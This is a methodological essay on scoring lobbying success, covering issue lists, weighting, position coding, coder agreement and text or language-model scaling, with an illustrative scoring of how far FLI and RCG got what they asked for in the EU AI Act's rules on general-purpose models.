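In *Flawed methodology and assumptions behind claim that business is losing* (2015), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, disputes Dür and colleagues' finding that business does worse than citizen groups. It gives the example of the car industry, which secured voluntary targets for carbon dioxide emissions in the 1990s instead of binding ones. When binding limits were later proposed, Dür and colleagues treated the result as a draw. Corporate Europe Observatory called it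 a victory because the industry had weakened and postponed long-overdue limits. Whichever label is better, a sample that begins with the European Commission's proposal leaves out the years before there was one. Dür and colleagues say that business may be quite successful at keeping issues off the agenda and that their study does not capture this.

Adding blocked bills to the sample doesn't fully solve the problem, because everyone's attainment score on them is still zero. Baumgartner and colleagues instead recorded whether each actor got all, some or none of what it wanted, so an organisation that wanted no change got "all" if nothing changed. An analyst can show successful blocking by reporting this measure beside the attainment score.

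A bill may be missing for reasons other than opposition, though, so the analyst should credit opponents with stopping it only if a document or a reliable witness shows that they did. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the idea of a nondecision was suggestive but had not become a useful analytical tool, partly because it did not separate covert control from a general bias in the political system. Legislators may also have ignored a licensing proposal because they were busy. More than 40% of the positions that Baumgartner and colleagues studied met a lack of interest, attention or support, which is a different obstacle from active opposition.

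Groups also censor themselves. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, but this doesn't show that the president has power over it. Similarly, a safety group that asks a friendly senator what can pass, and then asks for only that, will get a high score, but that won't show it had influence. In a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, Dür and colleagues said they had measured what lobbyists wanted, not what they came to accept as realistic, because otherwise any actor could look more successful by lowering its ambitions.

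### What counts as one issue

Taking the list of provisions from the final law is the quickest method but also the worst, because it leaves out every demand the law didn't grant. If a group made ten demands in its letter to the legislature and the law grants two, the group scores 20 when the list comes from the letter and 100 when it comes from the law.

Even a list taken from the group's letter needs to be shortened. INTEREURO kept only issues on which stakeholders disagreed, which removes easy wins, such as a study of AI risks that nobody opposed. But this rule can be unfair to a group that persuaded a company to drop its opposition to a provision before the hearings began. A provision should therefore stay on the list if any actor opposed it earlier.

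Scorers also have to decide where one issue ends and the next begins. Corporate Europe Observatory objected that a single scale cannot describe a proposal with hundreds of amendments, because a lobby can win on some parts and lose on others. Dür and colleagues replied that this was why they had scored issues within proposals rather than whole proposals. They still averaged only 1.6 issues per proposal. By contrast, Dür divided the EU's position in a single round of world trade talks into 19 aspects.

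Dividing a bill into more issues can reveal that a group won the one clause it needed and lost the rest. Dür warns that it also makes positions harder to find, since few lobbyists comment on everything. It also gives extra weight to whichever provisions the analyst divides. A duty to report safety incidents could be scored as one issue or as three: whether companies must report, how soon, and to whom. Splitting it would give a group that won the whole duty three wins instead of one.

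Two parts of a bill can reasonably be treated as separate issues if legislators could have adopted one without the other and the actors took different positions on the two parts. If a company accepted incident reports but opposed the reporting deadline, the deadline is a separate issue. If every actor either supported or opposed the whole package, it is one issue, however many subsections it has.

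Weights raise a similar problem, because someone has to choose them. Baumgartner and colleagues used a second measure of success that gave more credit to actors who sought and achieved more extensive change. It added up six kinds of goal, including changes to the federal budget, new laws and changes in the scope of government authority. The choice of measure made little difference to their main result, as the correlation between an organisation's resources and its success stayed below 0.10 on both. That is less reassuring for a single group with ten issues than for a study of more than 1,200 organisations. Their measure also reflects how much change an actor wanted, which may differ from how much it cared about the issue. For example, a safety group could care more about a small clause protecting whistleblowers than about a large new agency.

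### One record scored four ways

Suppose a safety group made ten demands on a bill. The final law fully meets two of them, a published safety plan and whistleblower protection, and contains nothing on the other eight. The group's mean score is 20.

Someone who knows the group might object that the two wins were its two priorities and should count four times as much as the other issues. The wins would then carry a weight of 8 out of 16, and the mean would rise to 50. Another analyst might split the safety plan into duties to write it, publish it and keep it up to date, which would give the group four wins out of twelve. A critic might add five unmet demands from the group's wider programme, including a training pause and a licensing system, which would leave two wins out of fifteen.

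| List | Calculation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten provisions, equal weights | 200 / 10 | 20 |
| The two wins weighted four times as heavily | 800 / 16 | 50 |
| One win split into three | 400 / 12 | 33 |
| Five unmet demands added | 200 / 15 | 13 |

The law, the group and the codes are the same in every row, but the highest score is almost four times the lowest. Larger adjustments would widen the gap. If each win has weight w and each loss has weight 1, the mean is 100w / (w + 4), which is 71 when w = 10. If the analyst instead splits one win into k parts, the mean is 100(k + 1) / (k + 9), which is 58 when k = 10.

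The weighted score is useful because it measures how much the group got of what it cared about most. The score of 13 is also useful, because it measures how far the law went towards the group's whole programme. The score of 33 adds nothing new unless the three parts of the safety plan were separately in dispute. Splitting the plan does no harm if the parts share the weight of the original provision. When each part gets a third of that weight, the mean returns to 20.

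Adding a failed bill with ten more demands, none of them granted, lowers the safety group's mean from 20 to 10. The mean for a company that opposed all twenty demands moves from −20 to −10, which still looks like a loss. Yet the company got what it wanted on eighteen of the twenty issues, up from eight of the first ten.

### Fixing the list in advance

The analyst can prevent much of this by writing the list from documents that predate the outcome, such as the bill as introduced and the groups' letters, testimony and consultation submissions. That way, knowing that a demand failed can't lead her to leave it out. This method misses issues that first appear in the last days of bargaining. Those belong on a separate list that notes when each one arose, so that readers can see the result with and without them.

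The sample includes failed bills on the same terms as successful ones, so the American bills include SB 1047. To find proposals that were never introduced as bills, Dür suggests both starting from published proposals and asking lobbyists about their latest work. There are only five main safety groups, so an analyst could interview staff at all of them, and at the companies that opposed them, about such proposals. Their recollections are too weak as evidence to combine with scores from legal texts, but a list of the proposals they recall would show roughly how much the sample leaves out.

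The analyst should also publish the list, with the source and date of each item and the reason for every split. When Corporate Europe Observatory complained that it was unclear which legislative battles Dür and colleagues had analysed, the researchers replied that the full list of proposals was in an online appendix. A critic who has such a list can name a missing issue and recalculate the score, which is more useful than a general suspicion that the sample is unfair.

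Finally, the analyst should report results for three lists of demands. The main list would contain the demands a group made about that particular bill, weighted equally. A second would add demands from the group's wider programme, and a third would give extra weight to whatever the group had called a priority before the outcome. If a group does better on one state's law than on another's under all three lists, the choice of list probably isn't causing the difference. If the order of the laws changes between lists, the analyst must specify which demands matter before saying on which law the group did better.

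## Placing a group's position on the scale

Once the list of issues is fixed, the analyst needs a number, x, for each group's position on each issue. She can get it from the group's own documents, an official who remembers the lobbying, a program that counts words, or a language model. There are only five main AI safety groups, so reading their documents by hand is practical, and the other sources are most useful as checks.

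### From a letter to a number

A group may make different demands about the same bill in a letter to a committee, testimony at a hearing, a joint letter and a position paper. The coder should decide which of these takes precedence before she reads any of them. One sensible order is the group's own first letter on the bill, then its testimony, then letters it signed with others, and finally its general position papers. She should also record the date of each document, because groups change their demands as a bill changes.

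The scorer needs a document that addresses the issue she is scoring. For example, she cannot use a group's reply to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI to determine the group's position on duties for general-purpose models, because the Commission was not yet considering such duties.

The next step is to write the codebook, the instructions on what counts as 0, 50 or 100 on each issue. A first draft rarely covers every case found in real documents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a dataset of AI rules, went through fourteen major versions of its codebook as cases came up that the codebook did not cover. Coders should therefore test a draft on a few documents, revise it, and then code everything again with the final version. They should also store the exact wording of each group's position next to its score, as the dataset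 does for each provision, so that anyone can check the decision.

In a 2020 consultation response quoted by Tallberg and colleagues, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) rejected self-regulation and wanted a "trusted external actor" to judge compliance with a future AI Act. PICUM works on migrants' rights and is not an AI safety group, but its demand fits the audit scale, where 100 is a yearly outside check and 50 is a yearly internal check or a one-off outside one. A codebook has to settle how to score such a demand.

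One coder gives the sentence 100 because PICUM rejects self-regulation, while another gives it 50 because PICUM does not say how often the check should happen. Both readings are defensible, so the codebook needs a rule. A good rule is to give 100 when a group demands an outside check without limiting it, since few lobbyists spell out every detail in a consultation reply. The codebook should also specify whether a government inspector counts as an outside auditor, because PICUM's "trusted external actor" could be either.

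Whether PICUM's position is coded as 50 or 100 can decide its score. If the law required a yearly outside audit (O = 100), PICUM's attainment score would be 100 with a code of 100, and 50 − 50 = 0 with a code of 50. If the law required a single outside check (O = 50), the attainment score would be 50 with either code, but the fractional score would be 0.5 with a code of 100 and 1 with a code of 50.

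Two people should code each document separately. Ideally, neither sees the group's name or knows what the final law contains, since a coder who knows that an audit requirement failed may read a vague sentence about audits as a weak demand. Keeping coders unaware of the outcome is hard for famous bills. When the two codes differ, a third coder decides, and the published record shows all three codes. The analyst must measure agreement on the original two codes, because coders who have discussed their differences will naturally agree.

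### How well the coders agree

Two coders who use only three values will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average squared difference between the two codes for the same position. Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, the average squared difference between any two codes drawn from the whole pool. Squaring makes a difference of 100 points count four times as much as one of 50.

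Suppose two coders place ten positions. Both place five at 100, two at 50 and one at 0. On each of the other two, one coder chooses 50 and the other 100. The observed disagreement is 2 × 50² / 10 = 500. Of the twenty codes, twelve are 100, six are 50 and two are 0, and the average squared difference over their 190 possible pairs is about 2,368. Alpha is therefore 1 − 500/2,368, or 0.79. By a common rule of thumb, 0.80 is reliable and about 0.67 is the lowest usable value.

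Alpha can be misleading when nearly all the codes are the same, which is likely with safety groups because they mostly ask for the full form of a duty. If two coders agree that nine positions are at 100 and split between 50 and 100 on the tenth, they agree 90% of the time. But alpha is 0, because observed and chance disagreement are both 250. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that coded AI incidents, gives the same warning about Cohen's kappa, a related measure, and advises reading it alongside the raw agreement rate. Including letters from the bill's opponents in the test also helps, since they add codes at the other end of the scale.

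Coders of AI policy seem to disagree more about whether an organisation is on a side than about which side it is on. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had two people label the expected effect of various AI policies on particular organisations as benefit, harm, neutral or uncertain. They agreed on 72.2% of 90 cases, but on 95.1% of those where both had chosen benefit or harm. These are judgements about effects, not positions, but a coder of lobbying letters has a similar problem with groups that mention an issue without clearly taking a view.

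Coders can also agree on the wrong code. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), a study of human and machine coding, found that the human coders shared an overly cautious interpretation on some codes. An outsider, preferably someone from one of the groups, could catch such errors by checking a sample of the agreed codes.

### Asking officials and asking the groups

Interviews can place groups that lobbied in person and wrote nothing. In *Information or Context*, another INTEREURO article, Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall compared officials' placements with 263 positions taken from documents. They found about the same agreement as Dür and colleagues had, with an alpha of 0.88. This alpha does not measure how often the two people who read the documents agreed with each other, which researchers need to know if they rely on documents.

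Hindsight can distort what people recall in interviews. INTEREURO chose its study period partly so that legislators would probably have finished with the proposals by the time of the interviews. The officials therefore usually knew who had won when they recalled what each lobbyist had wanted. Loehr analysed the text of submissions on the AI Act partly because interviewing the political actors could have affected the results.

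The officials also made little use of the scale's finer gradations. Bernhagen and colleagues report that 12% of the Commission's positions were between 0 and 5, 16% between 45 and 55, and 30% between 95 and 100. More than half were therefore at or near 0, 50 or 100, which is another reason to think that a three-value scale loses little information.

Tallberg and colleagues instead used the organisations' own answers to multiple-choice questions in the Commission's consultation, which ran from February to June 2020 and drew 1,216 contributions. They removed 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, which left 505. Businesses and their associations sent about 40% of these.

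Respondents had rated, from 1 to 5, the importance of six concerns about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and of six possible mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The researchers averaged each set of six ratings, so nobody had to interpret any text. All types of organisation were worried about AI and supported regulation. Businesses were less worried, with a predicted score of 3.92, compared with 4.39 for academic institutions and 4.60 for non-governmental organisations, and they wanted less demanding rules. Technology companies supported strict rules about as much as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

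The answers cannot show who succeeded, because the Commission did not propose the Act until the following year and the study has no outcome or reversion point to compare them with. They are also hard to use as values of x, since rating a requirement as important is not the same as choosing a point on a scale of possible laws. A company can sincerely rate human oversight as very important and still want a weak version of it. If the 1 to 5 scale were converted to 0 to 100, the average business would be at about 80 on the strictness of the rules, as if it wanted a law four fifths as strict as possible. But in the same consultation, the industry association Digital Europe wrote that the Act should "avoid burdensome requirements".

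### Counting words

Hand-coding is too slow for thousands of documents. Klüver's *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis* (2009) proposed estimating groups' positions by computer and comparing them with the resulting policy. Her book *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covered 2,696 interest groups on 56 issues, too many to assess by interviewing officials. She concluded that lobbying success depended on the information, citizen support and economic power of whole coalitions, not just of single groups.

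The method relies on a program called Wordfish, which assumes that organisations with different positions use certain words at different rates:

λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ)

Here λᵢⱼ is the expected number of times word j appears in document i. The α term (unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha) accounts for document length, and ψ accounts for how common each word is. The author's position is ω, and β is how strongly a word separates the two sides. If "burden" has a β of −1, moving an author one unit up the scale cuts the word's expected count to 37% of what it was. The program estimates all these values from the word counts alone, so nobody has to supply documents with known positions.

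But word counts can't distinguish "we support mandatory audits" from "we oppose mandatory audits" unless the two sides also differ in the rest of their vocabulary. Wordfish also sets the mean position on every issue to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. One unit may represent a small disagreement on one issue and a large one on another, so an analyst can't meaningfully average distances across issues or compare them between laws.

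Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, argued that lobbying documents do not meet the method's assumptions. The method works best on texts that similar authors wrote for the same purpose and in the same terminology, but the companies, unions and charities that respond to a consultation write about different parts of a proposal. For a consultation on carbon dioxide emissions from cars, they found only a limited match between computer estimates and hand-coding, and the two methods led to different conclusions about which groups had succeeded. Klüver (2015), in *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research*, answered each objection and maintained that researchers can still use the method successfully.

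In an independent test, *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations* (Egerod 2016) compared hand coding of 151 documents from three consultations on financial rules with 46 Wordfish runs on varying sets of those documents. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the groups in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.28 and ranged from −0.34 to 0.87. The low average supports the critics, while the best results support Klüver's view of what Wordfish can do. Wordfish did better when the documents were longer and more alike. After allowing for length and similarity, it also did better with more documents.

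Egerod concludes that Wordfish can work under the right conditions, but in two of the three consultations the correlation was negative until he removed documents, and he could tell which runs were good only because he had already done the hand-coding. In the venture capital consultation, Wordfish badly misplaced the Commission even in its best run. An error in the Commission's position affects every score, not just one group's. Egerod's simulations also suggest that errors in position make the causes of influence look weaker than they are.

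Bunea and Ibenskas's later article, *Estimating Interest Groups' Policy Positions through Content Analysis* (2016), advises choosing a method that suits the research question and the documents. Wordfish is a poor fit for five safety groups that write only a few pages each, in similar language and mostly on the same side.

### Language models as coders

Language models can usually tell support from opposition, and they cost little to run. The usual method comes from Le Mens and Gallego (2025). As *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) describes it, the researcher gives the model one sentence at a time, asks for a position on a stated scale, allows "NA" for sentences with no relevant content, and averages the answers over the document.

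According to *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026), Le Mens and Gallego's estimates correlated strongly with positions from experts and from crowds of paid coders. Benoit and colleagues (2025) used a related method in which several models summarised long texts before placing them. The models' placements correlated strongly with expert placements but only moderately with those from the Manifesto Project, which codes party manifestos by hand. So a model's apparent accuracy depends partly on which human coding researchers compare it with.

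Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had three models score every sentence of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European elections. They could compare 25 of the parties with an expert survey. The models ranked these parties in much the same order as the experts did but scored them all as greener. Corti and Siraj attribute this gap to the difference between what parties promise and what experts see them do. If they are right, the gap is not a problem for preference attainment, which is based on what groups ask for. But their scale has no neutral midpoint, which may also have raised the scores.

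If models do place everyone too high, a test of rank order will not detect it, and attainment scores can be badly wrong. Suppose a model adds 20 points to each position below the top of the scale, and the law moves from 0 to 50. A company that wants no law belongs at 0 and should score −50, but the model places it at 20, so it scores 20 − 30 = −10. A moderate group at 40 should score 30 but gets 50. The actors are in the right order, but the company's loss is understated by four fifths. Analysts should therefore compare a model's codes with human codes value by value, as alpha does.

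A model can also look better than it is if researchers test it on selected cases or against the person who wrote its prompt. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people think about distant policy risks, two people and a model coded 200 survey answers. The model's kappa was 0.91 with the person who had written its instructions and 0.80 with the other, similar to the 0.83 between the two people. On the 100 answers drawn at random, the model's kappa fell to 0.71 and 0.66, with wide margins of error, while the kappa between the two people was 0.80.

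Still, the best models are now good enough to be worth using. *The Law of Stop* cites studies by Choi (2024), in which GPT-4 did about as well as human coders in legal research, and Törnberg (2025), in which it was more accurate than human coders on political social media posts. *Agreement Is Not Quality* found that the best model was much closer to the best human than to the worst model. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns that commercial models' assessments of AI policy vary with both the prompt and the model.

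None of these tests used safety groups' letters about a bill, which are often conditional and full of references to section numbers. For these letters, a model is best used as a third coder alongside two people, after it has done well on a random sample of them. The analyst should remove the groups' names before giving the model the letters. Corti and Siraj told their models to ignore which party had written a manifesto but still gave them its name, so they cannot rule out that the models relied on what they already knew about the party. A recent model may also know what happened to a bill, and removing names will not fully hide that.

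### When the recorded position is misleading

A coder can follow the codebook perfectly and still record a position the group did not hold, or give the right position the wrong number. The table has an invented example of each of six common errors, all with RP = 0. The arrows run from the correct value to the recorded one.

| Error | Position | Outcome | Attainment score | Fractional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
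| Demand raised in order to bargain | 60 → 100 | 40 | 40 → 40 | 0.67 → 0.40 |
| Demand cut after a defeat | 100 → 60 | 40 | 40 → 40 | 0.40 → 0.67 |
| "Support if amended" read as opposition | 50 → 0 | 50 | +50 → −50 | 1.00 → none |
| Silence read as opposition | none → 0 | 50 | none → −50 | none → none |
| Joint letter weaker than the group's own view | 100 → 50 | 100 | 100 → 0 | 1.00 → 0 |
| Scale stretched by a more extreme group | 100 → 60 | 50 → 30 | 50 → 30 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

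A group that asks for more than it wants gets a lower fractional score, looks worse by simple distance and may lose paired comparisons to more candid groups. Its attainment score is affected only if the law goes further than the group really wanted. If the group wanted 60, asked for 100 and got 80, its score should be 60 − 20 = 40, but the coder records 80. Coders can rarely detect a bluff from public documents, so they usually can't correct this error. Interviews after the law has passed may help, though a group that lost may then claim that it never wanted more than it got.

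Cutting a demand after a defeat has the opposite effect. If a group lowers its request from 100 to 60 and the law ends at 40, its fractional score rises from 0.40 to 0.67 although it got nothing extra, while its attainment score stays at 40. Scoring against the group's first letter on the bill prevents this, and also reporting the score against its last letter shows how much it gave up. Companies' positions also change, as OpenAI's did in California, so the same rule should apply to them.

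A coder reading a "support if amended" letter, such as Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, may see "support" and place the writer at the bill's own position, or notice that the writer has not endorsed the bill and place the writer at 0. The second mistake is worse because it distorts every formula and can turn a gain into a loss. Coders can avoid both mistakes by ignoring the label and coding each requested amendment. A company that would accept a bill with an internal audit instead of an outside one is at 50 on audits, and it may be at 100 on issues where it accepts the bill as written.

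A group that says nothing about an issue has no position on it, so the coder should leave the cell blank. Corti and Siraj had their models follow a similar rule, leaving a blank for sentences that were not about the environment and giving a zero only to sentences that were neutral or opposed. Suppose a group asks for the full form of four duties and is silent on four others, and the law contains a weak form of all eight. The group's mean attainment score is 50 if the coder leaves the silent issues blank, but 0 if the coder enters zeros, because four false losses then cancel the four gains. Zeros also distort the distance and paired comparison scores, but not the fractional score, which is undefined for a group at the reversion point.

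A group can also write at length without taking a position, and that should be a blank too. In one of Egerod's consultations, a Bulgarian association of asset managers spent most of its submission describing how Bulgaria applied the existing rules.

Coalition letters tend to contain only what every signatory could accept. If one group wants yearly outside audits and its partners would agree only to internal ones, they will ask for internal audits in the joint letter. If the law then requires yearly outside audits, the first group gets everything it wanted but scores 0, because the formula treats the result as an overshoot. If the law requires only internal audits, the group's attainment score is correct but its fractional score is 1 instead of 0.5. A group's own letter should therefore override any joint one. If there is only a joint letter, the analyst should score it once, for the coalition,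 because scoring it separately for five signatories would count the same evidence five times.

When an extreme group stretches the scale, other groups' attainment scores and simple distances shrink. Their fractional scores and paired comparisons do not change, because every distance shrinks in the same proportion, which leaves ratios and rankings the same. Fixed anchors prevent the stretching but create a smaller problem. If the audit scale ends at yearly outside audits, a group that wants the government to license every large model is also placed at 100, and it appears fully satisfied when the law requires only those audits. Licensing therefore needs its own scale, with that group's position at 100 and the law's at 0.

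## The general-purpose model chapter of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no rules for general-purpose models. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, lists these rules among the parts legislators added later. They now form Chapter V, Articles 51 to 56. On an illustrative coding of seven issues, two AI safety groups that lobbied for such rules got about half of what they asked for. The result depends heavily on which text is used as the starting point, and one group's score turns negative if that is the European Parliament's 2023 text.

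### From no rules to six articles

The Commission's proposal regulated AI mainly by use. For example, it classed software for sorting job applications as high-risk, so the provider would have to meet a list of requirements that didn't apply to the provider of a language model with no set purpose. National authorities would enforce the Act and an AI Board would coordinate them, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*.

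The Council, which represents the member states, was the first institution to draft an article on general-purpose systems. Its Slovenian presidency's draft of late 2021 excluded them from the Act unless somebody put them to a regulated use. The Council adopted a stricter position in December 2022. According to its press release, *Council of EU* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that became part of high-risk ones. But the Commission would first have to consult, assess the impact and adopt a further act specifying how the requirements applied.

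The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) put duties into the law itself, in a new Article 28b on foundation models. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, the text defined these as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. Article 28b mentioned evaluation with independent experts as one suitable way to test a model, but didn't require it.

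The three institutions then negotiated a common text. Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed two tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. Google (2023) argued in a lobbying paper that any extra tier should depend on a model's tested performance, not on training computation, and that voluntary codes should settle the details. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", arguing that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology.

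Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), another law firm's commentary, attributes the reversal to pressure from domestic AI companies, and Verfassungsblog (2023) names Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The plan had no outside check on whether companies kept to their codes and no penalties if they didn't. Fortune (2023) reported that Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, told the three governments that Parliament could not accept the plan.

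On 28 November the Spanish presidency circulated a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All providers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. A model would be classed as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

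The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. The final text lowered the computation threshold to 10^25, so it covers more models. It moved the number of business users to a list of criteria the Commission weighs when it designates a model, and limited the evaluation duty to models with systemic risk.

### What the articles require

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has systemic risk. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

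The safety duties are in Article 55 and apply only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, which includes attacking it deliberately to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a unit of the Commission;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore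 need 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but it can seek to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

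Article 56 provides for codes of practice. A company can show that it complies with the chapter by following an approved code or in some other way. The chapter therefore keeps the idea of a code from the self-regulation plan but adds binding duties.

### What the safety groups asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first position paper on the Act on 4 August 2021. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed complete draft articles on general-purpose systems. Under these articles, the Act would cover such systems by default. Providers would have to assess foreseeable misuse, look regularly for new risks, register their systems in an EU database and meet the requirements for high-risk AI as far as possible. Before release, a notified body (an outside assessor authorised by a member state) would check the provider's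 quality management and technical documentation.

Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, updated these demands in July 2023 for the final negotiations. They kept the demand for a notified body and asked for an independent EU agency. They wanted "know your customer" checks, in which a provider finds out what its business customers plan to do with a model, keeps checking and cuts off access if necessary. Providers would have to build in automatic logs, and companies using the systems would have to tell the provider about events that posed a risk.

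FLI did not ask for a computation threshold. Brakel and Uuk opposed separate classes of general-purpose AI because companies might change how they sold a product to escape the stricter class. They interpreted Parliament's text as classifying GPT-4 as a foundation model but not Claude, because Anthropic offered Claude only as a stand-alone product.

Two other groups wanted tiers. On 27 September 2023, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* proposed three: generative AI systems (more than 400 providers), general-purpose models (about 14) and cutting-edge models (about 10). Duties would increase with the generality of a model's capabilities, with training computation as a proxy until somebody found a better measure.

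In October 2023, *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) set out the demands of Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG, "global catastrophic risks"), a science-policy organisation. RCG fits the definition of an AI safety group, though it is not one of the five main groups. It wanted strict duties for "frontier models" only, with an initial threshold of 10^24 operations, which seven models exceeded at the time. Independent experts would evaluate these models, and providers would manage risks throughout each model's life, check customers and report serious incidents. An AI Office with its own legal personality would oversee them.

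Safety groups agreed on outside evaluation and an independent regulator but disagreed about which models the law should cover. An average would hide that disagreement, so FLI and RCG have separate scores below. The Future Society's summary gives clear positions on only two of the seven issues, tiers and the use of computation, and the final text includes both.

### The scores

The codes are illustrative. FLI's positions come from its May 2022 paper, or from Brakel and Uuk for issues that first appear there. RCG's positions come from Bas. The reversion point (RP) is 0 on every issue because no other EU law placed these duties on model providers. O is the outcome in the Act as adopted in June 2024.

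| Issue | FLI position | RCG position | RP | O | FLI s | RCG s | Reason for the outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with safety duties | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | +50 | +50 | Only models with systemic risk have them |
| Risk assessment | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | +100 | +100 | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Outside evaluation | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 | +50 | Providers must evaluate, but their own staff may do it |
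| Incident reporting | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 (left out) | +100 | Providers must report to the AI Office |
| Central enforcement body | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | +50 | +50 | The AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Customer checks | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The chapter contains no such duty |
| Computation threshold | none | 100 | 0 | 50 | none | +50 | The threshold is ten times higher than RCG wanted |

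On the first issue, 100 means safety duties for all general-purpose models and 50 means duties for only the most advanced, so RCG asked for the weaker form and the Act adopted it. On incident reporting, FLI gets 50 because it wanted users to warn the provider but didn't ask for a provider's duty to warn the authorities. The Act went further, so FLI's average omits the issue as an overshoot. FLI has no code for the threshold because it didn't ask for a threshold, and its objection to tiers already counts under the first issue.

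FLI's mean is 250/5 = 50, with one demand met in full, three in part and one not at all. RCG's is 400/7, or about 57, with three met in full, three in part and one not at all. Both groups average 50 on the five issues included in both means, and RCG's higher mean comes from incident reporting.

A reasonable coder could score two of the items differently. Both groups asked for evaluation by outsiders, and the Act requires none, so a score of 0 instead of 50 would be defensible. That would lower FLI's mean to 40 and RCG's to 50. A coder who cares more about a regulator's powers than its independence could give the AI Office 100 instead of 50, since the Commission can fine providers directly. That change alone would raise FLI's mean to 60 and RCG's to 64.

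Customer checks are the clearest failure. Brakel and Uuk supplied the wording for a new paragraph of Article 28b, Microsoft had proposed a version of these checks, and OpenAI also favoured them, but the final chapter does not include any.

### Starting from a different text

The Commission's proposal scores 0 on all seven issues, so using it as the baseline gives the same results as using no law. The proposal's AI Board does not count as a central enforcement body because it only coordinates national authorities.

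Parliament's text scores 100 on the first issue, because it covered foundation models of every size. It also scores 100 on risk assessment, and on the central body because its AI Office would have been independent. It scores 50 on outside evaluation, which it suggested but did not require, and 0 on the rest. Bas complained that no version of the Act had adequately covered what providers must do after release, such as reporting serious incidents.

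The self-regulation plan scores 0 on every criterion. The Future of Life Institute's *Miles Apart* (2023) compared it with the other proposals that November and found that it contained none of the safety obligations in the others.

| Baseline text | FLI mean | RCG mean |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | +50 | +57 |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | −20 | +21 |
| Self-regulation plan, November 2023 | +50 | +57 |
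| Presidency compromise, 28 November 2023 | 0 | 0 |

FLI loses ground from Parliament's text because the final Act restricted the safety duties to fewer models and put the AI Office inside the Commission. RCG also loses on the AI Office, but it gains on incident reporting and the threshold. On the first issue, the same change hurts one group and helps the other:

FLI: |100 − 100| − |100 − 50| = −50

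RCG: |50 − 100| − |50 − 50| = +50

The formula treats RCG as having wanted the smaller models left out. This is a fair reading of its paper, which presented a tiered approach as a way to ease the burden on smaller providers.

The self-regulation plan is harder to code. Its sponsors called it mandatory, so a generous coder might give it 50 on the first issue, which would lower FLI's mean to 40 and RCG's to 50. With either score, safety groups did much better than they would have under the plan.

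The zeros in the last row mean that the compromise of 28 November has the same codes as the final Act. The scale is too coarse to register the two later changes: the tenfold cut in the threshold, which helped safety groups, and the removal of the evaluation duty for ordinary models, which did not.

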